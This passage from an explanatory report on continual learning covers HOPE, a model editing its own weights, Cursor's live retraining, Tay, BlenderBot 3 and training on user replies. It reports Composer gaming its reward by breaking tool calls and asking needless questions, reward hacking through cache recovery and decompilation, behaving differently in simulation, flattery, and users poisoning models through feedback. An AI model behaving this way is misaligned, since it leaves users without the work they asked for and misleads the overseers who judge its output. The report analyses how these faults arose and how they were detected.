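| Cartridges | A small trained component that goes in front of the context | Compresses documents into the component and leaves the main weights frozen |
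| In-place TTT | Some weights, temporarily | Adjusts them while reading an input, then resets them |

Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after stage i. If there are K stages, the change in an old skill by the end is

R(K, j) − R(j, j)

For example, a model that scores 60% on finance just after learning it and 35% after going on to learn biology has lost 25 points. (These scores are invented.) The researchers also measured whether earlier stages help with a task before the model trains on it:

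R(j−1, j) − R(0, j)

where R(0, j) is the score of the original model.

**New domains.** The model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised finance performance by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all the gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE was only slightly more stable. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above the original model's score on all three tasks. Cartridges and In-place TTT forgot less than the prompt methods but learned little.

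Part of GEPA's loss may come from the test's design. Each task required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so rewriting the prompt for biology could have lowered the finance score even if the model's financial skill was unchanged. The experiment also required GEPA to keep updating one prompt across all three stages. In practice, a developer could save the finance prompt and reuse it for financial questions.

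To test learning of facts that go out of date, the researchers trained the model on facts that had changed between Wikipedia snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026. They then asked about both changed and unchanged facts and scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. GEPA did best on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 on the last set, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA chose its prompts using only their results on changed facts, which would explain both scores. SDFT, the best method for new domains, dropped from about 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts. GRPO gained an average of 1.6 points on changed facts without such a drop on unchanged facts.

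Much of the damage disappeared when the researchers cleaned up the test. Many of the Wikipedia "changes" were only reformatted names or reordered lists. After the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer harmed the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the changed ones. Only GRPO and SDPO clearly scored above the original model, reaching about 0.22 on the last set; SDPO started at 0.17. The first version of the test is therefore weak evidence that learning new facts destroys old ones. There is better evidence that most of these methods taught the model few new facts.

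**Weak patterns over time.** In one test, the model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year of reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. The original model was right about half the time. GEPA, which wrote general advice about financial analysis into the prompt, did worse on later years, and so did ACE. GRPO also got worse, probably because share prices often move for reasons unrelated to the report, which made the reward unreliable.

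SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, but this is weak evidence that training helped. By then only one later year remained to test on, with just 50 held-out filings. An accuracy of 62% would be 31 correct predictions, when guessing gives about 25.

**Learning from one's own actions.** The last test used chains of tasks in a web application, such as creating a Gmail label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Text worked well here. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of a larger model, with 32 billion weights, from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success rate from zero to 40.0%. These results can't be used to rank the two approaches, because the models and teachers differed. Both approaches had little success on ten-step chains, where the fine-tuned model completed 6.7%.

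None of the eight methods involves looking up the relevant note or the current Wikipedia page when a question arrives, although many products already do this. Lookup would be the obvious method to try first for a single changed tax limit, and looking up separate rules helped Tablan and colleagues' banking agent considerably. The case for training is stronger when a model has to combine several skills or extract a weak pattern from thousands of documents, since neither fits easily into a few pages of advice. Even in those cases, the researchers warn against treating their results as a ranking, because a larger model might use a prompt much better than Qwen3-8B does.

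Training also needs more equipment than prompting. Each training stage took up to an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips, while the prompt experiments ran on commercial services and cost about $1,000 in total, including development.

### HOPE: fast and slow weights

Ordinary fine-tuning happens between periods of use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes HOPE, a model that changes parts of itself while it reads. The work comes mainly from Google.

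A standard language model has two main kinds of component. Attention relates each token to the others in the context and adapts immediately, but keeps nothing once the text is gone. The feedforward blocks hold much of what the model learned in training and don't change during use. Behrouz and colleagues describe these as the two extremes of updating, constantly and never, and want components that update at rates in between.

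HOPE replaces each feedforward block with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. Block ℓ waits until it has processed C_ℓ tokens, then adjusts its weights w_ℓ:

w_ℓ ← w_ℓ − η_ℓ · (sum of the gradients over those C_ℓ tokens)

A gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error most quickly, so subtracting it from the weights reduces the error. The learning rate η_ℓ sets the size of the step. One block might update every 500 tokens and another every 8,000. If new text overwrites knowledge in the fast block, the slow block may still hold it, and the design lets some of it pass back. HOPE also replaces attention with a module that generates its own learning targets and learning rates.

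The HOPE models built from scratch were small, with 760 million to 1.3 billion weights. Behrouz and colleagues also converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, keeping their attention mechanism and training them on another 15 billion tokens. In tests of learning new categories of text one after another, the converted models did better than the same Llama models that kept their ordinary blocks and received the same extra training.

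In the most relevant test for continual learning, models learned to translate two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, into English from material in their context. When an ordinary model learned the languages one after the other, it lost most of what it had gained. The version of HOPE with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as the ordinary model had when it learned each language separately.

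HOPE was much worse than a standard model at finding a particular item among similar ones in a long text. Behrouz and colleagues trained the models from scratch and tested them on texts of 16,000 tokens. Full HOPE found the right item 14.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the standard model and 60.8% for a version of HOPE that kept ordinary attention. That difference could matter more than HOPE's advantage on new languages to someone who needs the model to retrieve a particular tax limit. Full HOPE did better when the hidden item was a simple passkey, 100% to 79.8%.

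Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea already existed and that HOPE was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still have to prepare the training material and decide when each part of the model should update. To learn as people do, a system would have to find its own material in new experience and work out what problem it was solving. Liu also warned that several learning systems running together are hard to control, because it may be unclear which one caused a mistake.

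The experiments support much of this criticism. They show less forgetting in material that researchers had arranged into tasks, but don't test whether a model can learn a job over months of use. When an investor asked Behrouz whether the work was enough for continual learning, he said he doubted it. But Liu sets a high standard. A model that forgot somewhat less could still be useful to a developer that now has to mix old examples into every round of training.

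### How a model edited its own weights

HOPE needs a new architecture and still uses gradients. Fan and colleagues let a 27-billion-weight model edit itself without either, so it had to choose each change by reasoning about its own behaviour. Its gain of 6.6 percentage points came from the best of eight sessions.

Each session began with a report on how the model had answered 256 practice problems. In an earlier session of the same kind, 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of those it finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it had trouble stopping. On one held-out problem, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times and never gave an answer.

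The model could run itself up to 20 times in a session, and usually looked for a cause in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. In the earlier session, it averaged these states over 20 answers that had finished and 20 that hadn't, and took the direction u from one average to the other. It then weakened that direction in two weight matrices W of an early layer:

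W ← W − 0.05 · u uᵀ W

This removes 5% of what the matrix writes along u and changes nothing else. The model had first tried editing later layers, where the two kinds of answer differed most, but those edits made it worse in its tests. In each test, it answered the same practice problems with and without the edit, using the same random seeds. The model did better with the early-layer edit in all three tests of that edit, but accuracy on the 490 unseen problems rose by only 1.1 points.

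For the next eight sessions, Fan and colleagues added a final check on reserved problems. The model submitted nothing in five of them, either because its own tests had rejected every edit or because the check showed almost no gain. It submitted these three:

| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting by 3.0 in seven layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
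| 2 | Subtracted a measured direction in the last layer | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Raised the same timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The timing setting is a group of weights that, according to the model's output, controls how quickly certain layers discard earlier text. Raising it was meant to stop long reasoning from getting stuck. With the edit from session 8, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, so most of the gain probably came from more answers finishing within the token limit.

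The eight sessions didn't build on one another, although Fan and colleagues describe the model in use as getting better over them. Each session started from the original weights, and the check compared each edit with the original model instead of the last edit submitted. On the reserved problems, the edit from session 2 did better than the one from session 8, so a developer who relied on that check would have kept the weaker edit. The two sets of tests also allowed answers of different lengths, which may be why their results differed.

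The model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. After researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, the copy could not solve any of the 200 test problems. Told only that some values were corrupt, the undamaged model found a weight 1,397 times larger than the typical one in its matrix, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy then solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought it to 55.0%. The diagnosis is impressive, but a developer with a saved checkpoint could restore all of the lost accuracy by loading it.

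The successful edits helped the model use mathematical ability it already had, but taught it no new facts or skills. That is the main limitation for the dispute between Patel and Lambert, because correcting the 500-euro limit would require finding where the model stores that fact and changing it without disturbing others. All 490 problems were mathematical, so the 6.6-point gain can't show whether the edit damaged answers on other subjects. Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating every self-edited model for safety as well as performance, and having a person approve it before use.

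### Products that learn in use

No widely used language model is publicly known to work like HOPE or to rewrite its own weights, and both remain research results. Cursor retrains its coding model every few hours, but this is conventional training done often. Social media feeds come closer to learning continually, because their algorithms adjust to users' interests in real time. Lambert, as quoted by Transformer, sees these feeds as a warning and, given companies' incentives, would rather not offer continual learning to the public at all.

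Some new companies are working on the assumption that text won't be enough. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram aims to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model has the kind of knowledge of a company that an employee gains over several years. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Both company descriptions come from a venture capital firm's podcast pages, which describe aims but give no test results.

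A company offering such a service could give each customer a separate set of weights to keep one customer's errors from reaching the others, but it would then have to store and test every set.

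## Cursor's coding model, retrained on user behaviour every few hours

Cursor makes a code editor with AI models built in. In 2025 and 2026 it retrained two of those models on its customers' behaviour and released new weights several times a day. Microsoft and Meta had earlier tried to improve public chatbots through contact with their users. Microsoft withdrew Tay within days, while Meta retrained BlenderBot 3 slowly and filtered what users taught it.

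### Tay and BlenderBot 3

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) states that the company had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot. Within 24 hours, some users carried out a coordinated attack and Tay posted offensive tweets. Microsoft took it offline and apologised.

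It is unclear whether the attack changed Tay's weights. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes a bot that first parroted users and later produced offensive posts of its own. Parroting requires no learning, because the user's words are already in the context. The later posts could have come from new weights, saved conversations or what a user had just typed. Microsoft blamed a vulnerability but didn't describe it. The incident shows that a public chatbot attracts people who want it to misbehave, but is weak evidence that retraining is dangerous.

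Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for American adults in August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) called it an agent that "continually" learns, but they explained in a footnote that Meta would train it in successive large batches, not while people were using it. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and could give a reason for a thumbs-down. A separate classifier checked both sides of the conversation, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe.

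Meta's researchers also prepared for malicious users. In a benchmark where half the users were trolls, ordinary training produced an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when all the users were helpful. Removing examples that looked suspicious on their own reduced the 31% to 19%. Also considering each user's other messages reduced it to 12%, since a troll's message may look innocent until it is read alongside the others.

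Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that about 30% of participants held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. Users' ratings were also unreliable. Paid raters approved of 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical and 46% of those marked as inappropriate. Meta therefore trained a reward model on the users' clicks, about 23,000 judgements from paid raters and some existing safety data, and used it to label messages as good or bad for training. Paid raters judged 94.4% of the retrained model's responses to be good, up from 85.3%.

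That comparison used only harmless conversations. In tests on a smaller version of BlenderBot, training on the same kind of labels, which gave answers a general quality score that included safety, did not make the model safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe responses fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. That share rose above 99% when the researchers added examples of changing the subject in unsafe conversations, and counterexamples to stop the model from doing so in safe ones.

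### Cursor's Tab model

Meta published its retrained model ten months after launching the original. Cursor reduced the interval to hours, starting with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025, so Cursor had plenty of acceptances and rejections to learn from.

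Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so the model gets the highest expected reward by showing nothing when p is lower. Cursor's actual reward also depended on the size of the suggestion and whether it led to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

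The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, a programmer who used to accept 30 of 100 suggestions would now accept about 30 of 79. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

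### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent model, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trains it mainly by reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions designed to resemble real ones as closely as possible.

A simulation can copy a programmer's computer more easily than it can copy the programmer. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment, and then behaves differently. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a further stage of training that uses real sessions:

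1. Cursor serves a checkpoint with weights θ_k to its users.
2. Its software records billions of tokens of interaction and converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training software uses the rewards to adjust all the weights, which gives θ_(k+1).
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor serves θ_(k+1) and starts again.

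The whole cycle takes about five hours. Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, and sending a full copy to distant servers each time would be slow, so Cursor's engineers send a compressed record of the changes instead. The servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load the new version.

Real sessions can't replace simulated ones. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, so the training software can compare each attempt's reward with the average, which is the b in the formula for OpenAI's goblin training. A real user sees only one answer, so there is no such average and the reward is harder to interpret. Failed experiments also affect real users, who would stop using a bad model and therefore stop providing feedback. For these reasons, Cassano regards live training as a way to improve a model that is already good.

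### Why the data should come from the current model

The update formula from the goblin case reliably points towards a higher average reward only if the answers y come from the current model, π_θ. Researchers call data that meet this condition on-policy. Once the weights change, the answers already recorded come from an older version of the model and are no longer on-policy.

Suppose a checkpoint responds to a certain kind of request by editing the code 90% of the time and asking a question 10% of the time. In 1,000 sessions, users react to 900 edits and 100 questions. If an update makes the model ask questions half the time, the developer can reuse the old data only by reweighting it. Each question now counts five times (0.5 / 0.1) and each edit about 0.56 times (0.5 / 0.9). Half of the new estimate then depends on 100 reactions, and any fluke among them counts fivefold. (These numbers are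 invented.)

Reweighting also can't show how users would react to the new behaviour. They may not mind if the model asks a question in one request out of ten, but they may well mind if it asks in one out of two. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on old data makes a behaviour more likely to grow past the point where it helps. Cursor avoids most of this problem by releasing each new checkpoint and collecting users' reactions to it before the next update.

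### The trial of Composer 1.5

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among people who used Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. With the retrained version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delay fell by 10.3%.

Jackson and colleagues give neither the number of users nor a margin of error, so it is hard to tell how certain the two smaller gains are. Those two measures also seem close to what the training rewarded. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, and Cassano describes looking for signs that users were happy or unhappy with an answer. The trial is good evidence that the training increased what Cursor set out to increase, but weaker evidence that the code was better, because a model can raise the share of its edits that users keep by avoiding difficult ones. Composer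 learned to do this at one point, although Cursor doesn't link that episode to the trial.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

The first fault in Composer's reward came from a rule for cleaning the data. When Composer wrote an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file, Cursor discarded the example. The model learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

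A simplified reward shows why. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a hard task. An honest attempt earns on average

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A broken call earns nothing, which is better than −0.6. Training never rewards the broken call directly, since the example is missing from the data. But training makes honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, the broken call becomes more likely. This shift is enough to produce the habit without any plan to deceive, although Jackson and colleagues describe the model as breaking its calls deliberately.

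Cursor fixed the rule by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1 in the simplified version, the honest attempt is again the better choice because it earns −0.6.

The second fault was harder to spot because Cursor wants Composer to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. The reward penalised bad edits but not the absence of an edit, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. If a kept edit earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1 and a question earns 0, then an edit with probability q of being kept earns 2q − 1 on average. Asking a question therefore earns more whenever q is below one half, even if the request is clear.

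Tab's reward has the same structure, except that Tab shows nothing where Composer asks a question. This works for Tab because the programmer didn't ask for a suggestion and loses little when none appears. A programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug still has the bug after answering a needless question. According to Jackson and colleagues, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not changed the reward.

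Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate. It hasn't published the new function. One possible fix is to penalise each question. With a penalty of 0.3, an edit with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.2, which is better than asking, while one with a 20% chance has an expected reward of −0.6, which is worse. Too high a penalty would bring back the overeager editing that Cursor also wants to avoid.

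Tests before release might not catch such a habit. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists a test of whether the model refrains from editing when a user only wants an answer. A model that asks too many questions could score very well on it. A developer has to measure how often the model edits across many sessions to find the problem, much as OpenAI found the goblins by counting words.

### Users as a check on the reward

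Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit faults anywhere in the chain from data collection to reward. But they also think cheating is less likely to go unnoticed, because real users need working code, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They conclude that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

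The argument depends heavily on that condition, which didn't hold for either fault. In both cases, Cursor's staff rather than its users had to recognise the pattern, work out which rule had caused it and repair the reward. Even a reward that captured users' wishes perfectly could favour bad code, just as training on ratings led GPT-4o to flatter people. For example, a programmer may keep an edit with a security hole because the code runs and nobody has noticed the hole.

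Frequent retraining makes this worse. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a bug appears a week later, Cursor may already have released more than 30 further checkpoints, all trained on data in which the faulty edit could have counted as a success. Cursor may also have to lengthen the interval between checkpoints as agents take on tasks that last hours, because users will react less often, though they will be judging a complete result instead of a single edit. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen the cycle for such tasks after shortening it to find stable training settings.

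Small losses could also add up over many releases. If Cursor compared each checkpoint only with the previous one, a drop of 0.1 points might be dismissed as insignificant every time and still amount to 3 points after 30 releases. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

### What happens to one person's correction

Cursor's retraining cycle shortens the time between releases from months to five hours, but each checkpoint's weights stay frozen during use. Telling Composer that a project uses its own date library therefore helps only in that session.

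The next checkpoint may not have learned about the library either. The training signal is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make any progress, so one correction is a tiny part of an update. A reward might record that the programmer was dissatisfied, but not which library to use. Programmers on other projects may want the standard library, and their reactions would push the weights the other way. The method suits habits that most users like or dislike, such as slow answers or unwanted edits. A written note still works better for a fact that matters to only one project.

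Pooling offers some protection, since one user who lies to Composer can hardly affect anyone else, unlike one who plants a lie in a shared memory store. A coordinated group could have more influence, and Jackson and colleagues don't describe anything like Meta's filtering of malicious users. Keeping bad code in a real project takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-up button, which may discourage some attackers, but that doesn't settle who should decide which reactions the model learns from.

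Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Training on one company's sessions would bring the model closer to that company's coding habits, but would leave less data for each update, a serious drawback for a method that depends on large batches.

### Developments since March 2026

In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described a way to give the model more information than a single reward provides. A session can include hundreds of tool calls, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final score. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint, moving π_θ(y | x) towards π_θ(y | x, c) for that step, where c is the hint. This stores a correction from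 the context in the weights, although Cursor constructs the hints itself and doesn't describe taking them from users' messages.

Composer 2.5 also found new ways to cheat in simulated tasks. In some tasks, it had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor found these cases with monitoring tools, so reward hacking can be detected without live users.

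Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and presented Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early result of their joint work. By November, the menu on Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* page listed Grok under its models but no longer listed Composer. Neither the Composer 2.5 post nor the SpaceX announcement mentions retraining on live use, so it is unclear whether Cursor still does this or has applied the method to Grok.

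In 2025, Jackson and colleagues considered Cursor's approach unusual because most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples, and released a named model every few months. Cursor's competitor Cognition still publishes named releases. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presents a coding model that succeeds SWE-1.7 and that the company made by further training Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. A company that publishes named releases could still retrain its model between them without announcing it.

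Cassano recommends that other companies train models for their own products if they generate a lot of tokens and have a product to optimise against. Few companies have as much usage as Cursor, which collects billions of tokens for each update. A smaller company might need weeks to gather that much data, which would put it close to an ordinary release schedule.

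## Training a model on its users' replies

Cursor turns each user's reaction into a score, which leaves out most of what the user said. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model on the reply itself. Their method improved an open model on several tests, but it can't check whether a user is right. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied this problem in small models that trained every night on the day's work. Most of them improved within days, but many then lost those gains, and some ended up worse than when they started.

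### Scoring an answer twice

A model that has just read a complaint can often write a better answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this ability to train it. Let x be the conversation up to the user's request, y the model's answer and o the user's reply. Their software puts o next to the original request, with a note that it is a future message to use as guidance. The model then recalculates the probability of each token in the answer it already gave. The signal for token y_i is

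A_i = log [ π_θ(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

where y_<i is the part of the answer before that token. The signal is positive if the reply makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the first few signals might be:

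| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| "," | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| "water" | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.11 |

The signal is by far the strongest at the comma because the model continued there instead of stopping. After the comma, "water" is a likely next word with or without the complaint.

Training then moves the weights by an amount roughly proportional to

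Σ_i A_i · ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i)

The training that produced OpenAI's goblins multiplied the whole answer by a single reward, so it could reinforce a goblin along with the jokes around it. This method gives each token its own multiplier, so the comma can become less likely while "YES" becomes more likely. After enough such updates, the model should stop after "YES" without a user having to complain.

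This is called self-distillation, because the model learns from what it would have done with more information. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in a similar way, but on hints that the company constructed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) had earlier used the same signal with error messages from programs instead of users' replies. An error message reliably shows that a program failed, but a user can be mistaken or lying.

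The method is better suited to correcting style than facts. Suppose the accountant replies that the write-off limit is now 800 euros, which raises the probability of "800" from 0.10 to 0.95, as in the earlier example. The signal for "800" is log 9.5, or about 2.25. But Kleine Buening and colleagues used a version of the method that needs less computation and scores only one token at each point in the answer. If that token is "500", the update makes "500" less likely without directly favouring "800" over other figures.

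### Training on 14,000 conversations

The training data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The researchers used an existing selection of about 3% of it, chosen for signs of feedback such as dissatisfaction or requests for changes. About 14,000 of these conversations included at least one user reply to an answer, with about 50,000 replies in total. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of conversations picked at random.

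| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After selected conversations | After random conversations | Qwen3-4B before | After selected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Mathematics and coding (Arena-Hard v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
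| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests when trained on the selected conversations, but the individual gains are small. Its 1.1-point gain on IFEval, for example, is about six of the test's 541 prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much more on general requests but lost 1.2 points in mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret users' replies.

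Copying GPT's answers did not produce the gains. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the answers in the same conversations, its score on general requests fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those answers were poor, which is why users had complained about them.

Irrelevant replies seem to do little harm. In one example, a user asked for an email and then asked for 27 times 4. The second request hardly changed the probabilities of the words in the email, so the signal was close to zero throughout. That may be why Qwen3-8B lost only 0.6 points in mathematics and coding even when it was trained on the random conversations.

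Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had less success with the method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They applied it to conversations in which a simulated user commented on each model's own answers. Qwen3-8B's average score on new requests rose only from 49.2 to 49.6, and the average for a model with 14 billion weights fell from 49.8 to 48.7.

### Corrections, preferences and praise

A user's reply can be sincere and clear, yet training on it can still make the model worse for other users. Only 47.9% of the real complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected passed their check for feedback that applies to everyone. If a developer also trained on the rest, one user's request for vegan pasta could lead the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

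Li and colleagues therefore split each reply into parts before training. If an accountant writes "The limit is 800, put it in a table, and then draft a letter to my client", the first part is a correction that any good answer must include. The second is a preference that may not suit other users, and the third is a new task that gives no information about the old answer. In replies from real conversations, Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the parts as corrections, 43% as preferences and 38% as nothing to learn from.

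They then trained two adapters, one that learns the corrections as default behaviour and one that reads each finished answer and decides whether an optional preference fits. This raised the two models' averages to 55.9 and 53.2. When a single adapter learned both corrections and preferences, the 14-billion-weight model scored 51.1. Separating the two helps, but the model being trained also does the sorting, so when it misreads a reply, it trains on the misreading.

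Praise can be a worse training signal than complaints. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that many of the requests users followed with praise in Chatbot Arena conversations were attempts to get a model to do something harmful, and that the praise encouraged it to comply. A developer who rewarded every response that users praised would train the model to give in to such requests.

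Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of users' complaints is useful for training. They had a stronger model write new answers, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two small models on the results. Training on answers written with the complaint mostly helped more on short questions, but it gave worse results on long, complex requests in all four comparisons. One possible reason is that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when a request already spells everything out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues are more hopeful about user feedback, but their experiments measured revised answers and don't show that a model trained on complaints does better on new requests.

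### Users who want the wrong thing

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect their method to work. Suppose that users choose their replies according to how satisfied they are, and that the model treats each reply as evidence about which answer would have been best. The signal for a whole answer then averages out to

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r is the user's satisfaction with the answer and Z is a normalising term. Training on the signal would therefore tend to make users more satisfied.

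The researchers call these assumptions idealised, and the YES or NO example shows one problem with them. People complain about wordiness mostly after wordy answers, so a model that treated the complaint purely as evidence of what the answer had been would make the wordy answer more likely. The complaint makes the wordy answer less likely only because the accompanying note presents it as guidance.

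Even if the argument holds, r measures the satisfaction of whoever is replying. Users who enjoy flattery would train the model to flatter them, much as thumbs-up clicks did with GPT-4o. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meant replies from hostile ones, and that users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

A model can change quickly under this training. The researchers had Qwen3-4B learn from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 replies, a judge preferred the trained model's style to the original's more than 85% of the time. After 250 replies, the simulated user switched to preferring the opposite style, and the model soon adapted. The same model played the user and judged the results, so the exact figures may overstate how well the method works. But a user who wanted the model to be less cautious might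 not need many more replies than one who wanted it to be brief.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single ordinary user of a model trained on votes could change its behavior lastingly for everyone, including by making it state false facts and write less secure code. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding principles to the note that accompanies each reply so that the model would interpret feedback in light of them.

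### A small model that trains every night

Kongsilp asked who should decide what a model learns from. Each day, the model attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt. A judge then picks the attempts that seem successful. At night, the software trains an adapter to imitate them, along with recent lessons from earlier nights, while the main weights stay frozen. If the judge accepts a failed attempt, the model learns to repeat the failure.

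Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated lives, some a year long. In 115 of them, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, bought products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Regular exams on 50 tasks it never practised measured how well its purchases matched the requests, from 0 to 100. It scored about 13 before any training.

The table shows average scores under each judge. The three versions of the separate reader come from later experiments. The first faced the same blunt user as the other judges, while the second and third faced a more realistic one.

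| Judge | What it sees | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 | 61 after a year (one life) |
| Stated verdict | The user's type of reaction, read without error | 42 | |
| The model itself | Its own actions | 27 | |
| The model itself | Its own actions and the user's words | 23 | 5 after a year (separate lives) |
| Separate reader, version 1 | The request and the user's reaction | 40 | |
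| Separate reader, version 2 | The same | 23 | |
| Separate reader, version 3 | The same | 45 | 15 on day 60 |
| No training | | 14 | |

When the model judged its own work, it at first learned about as fast as it did from the true outcome. By day 7 it averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. All nine of these lives declined in the second week. In the year-long test, the average peaked at 52 around day 6 and had returned to its starting level by day 14. Three of the five lives ended the year at zero. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, but the decline continued with all of them.

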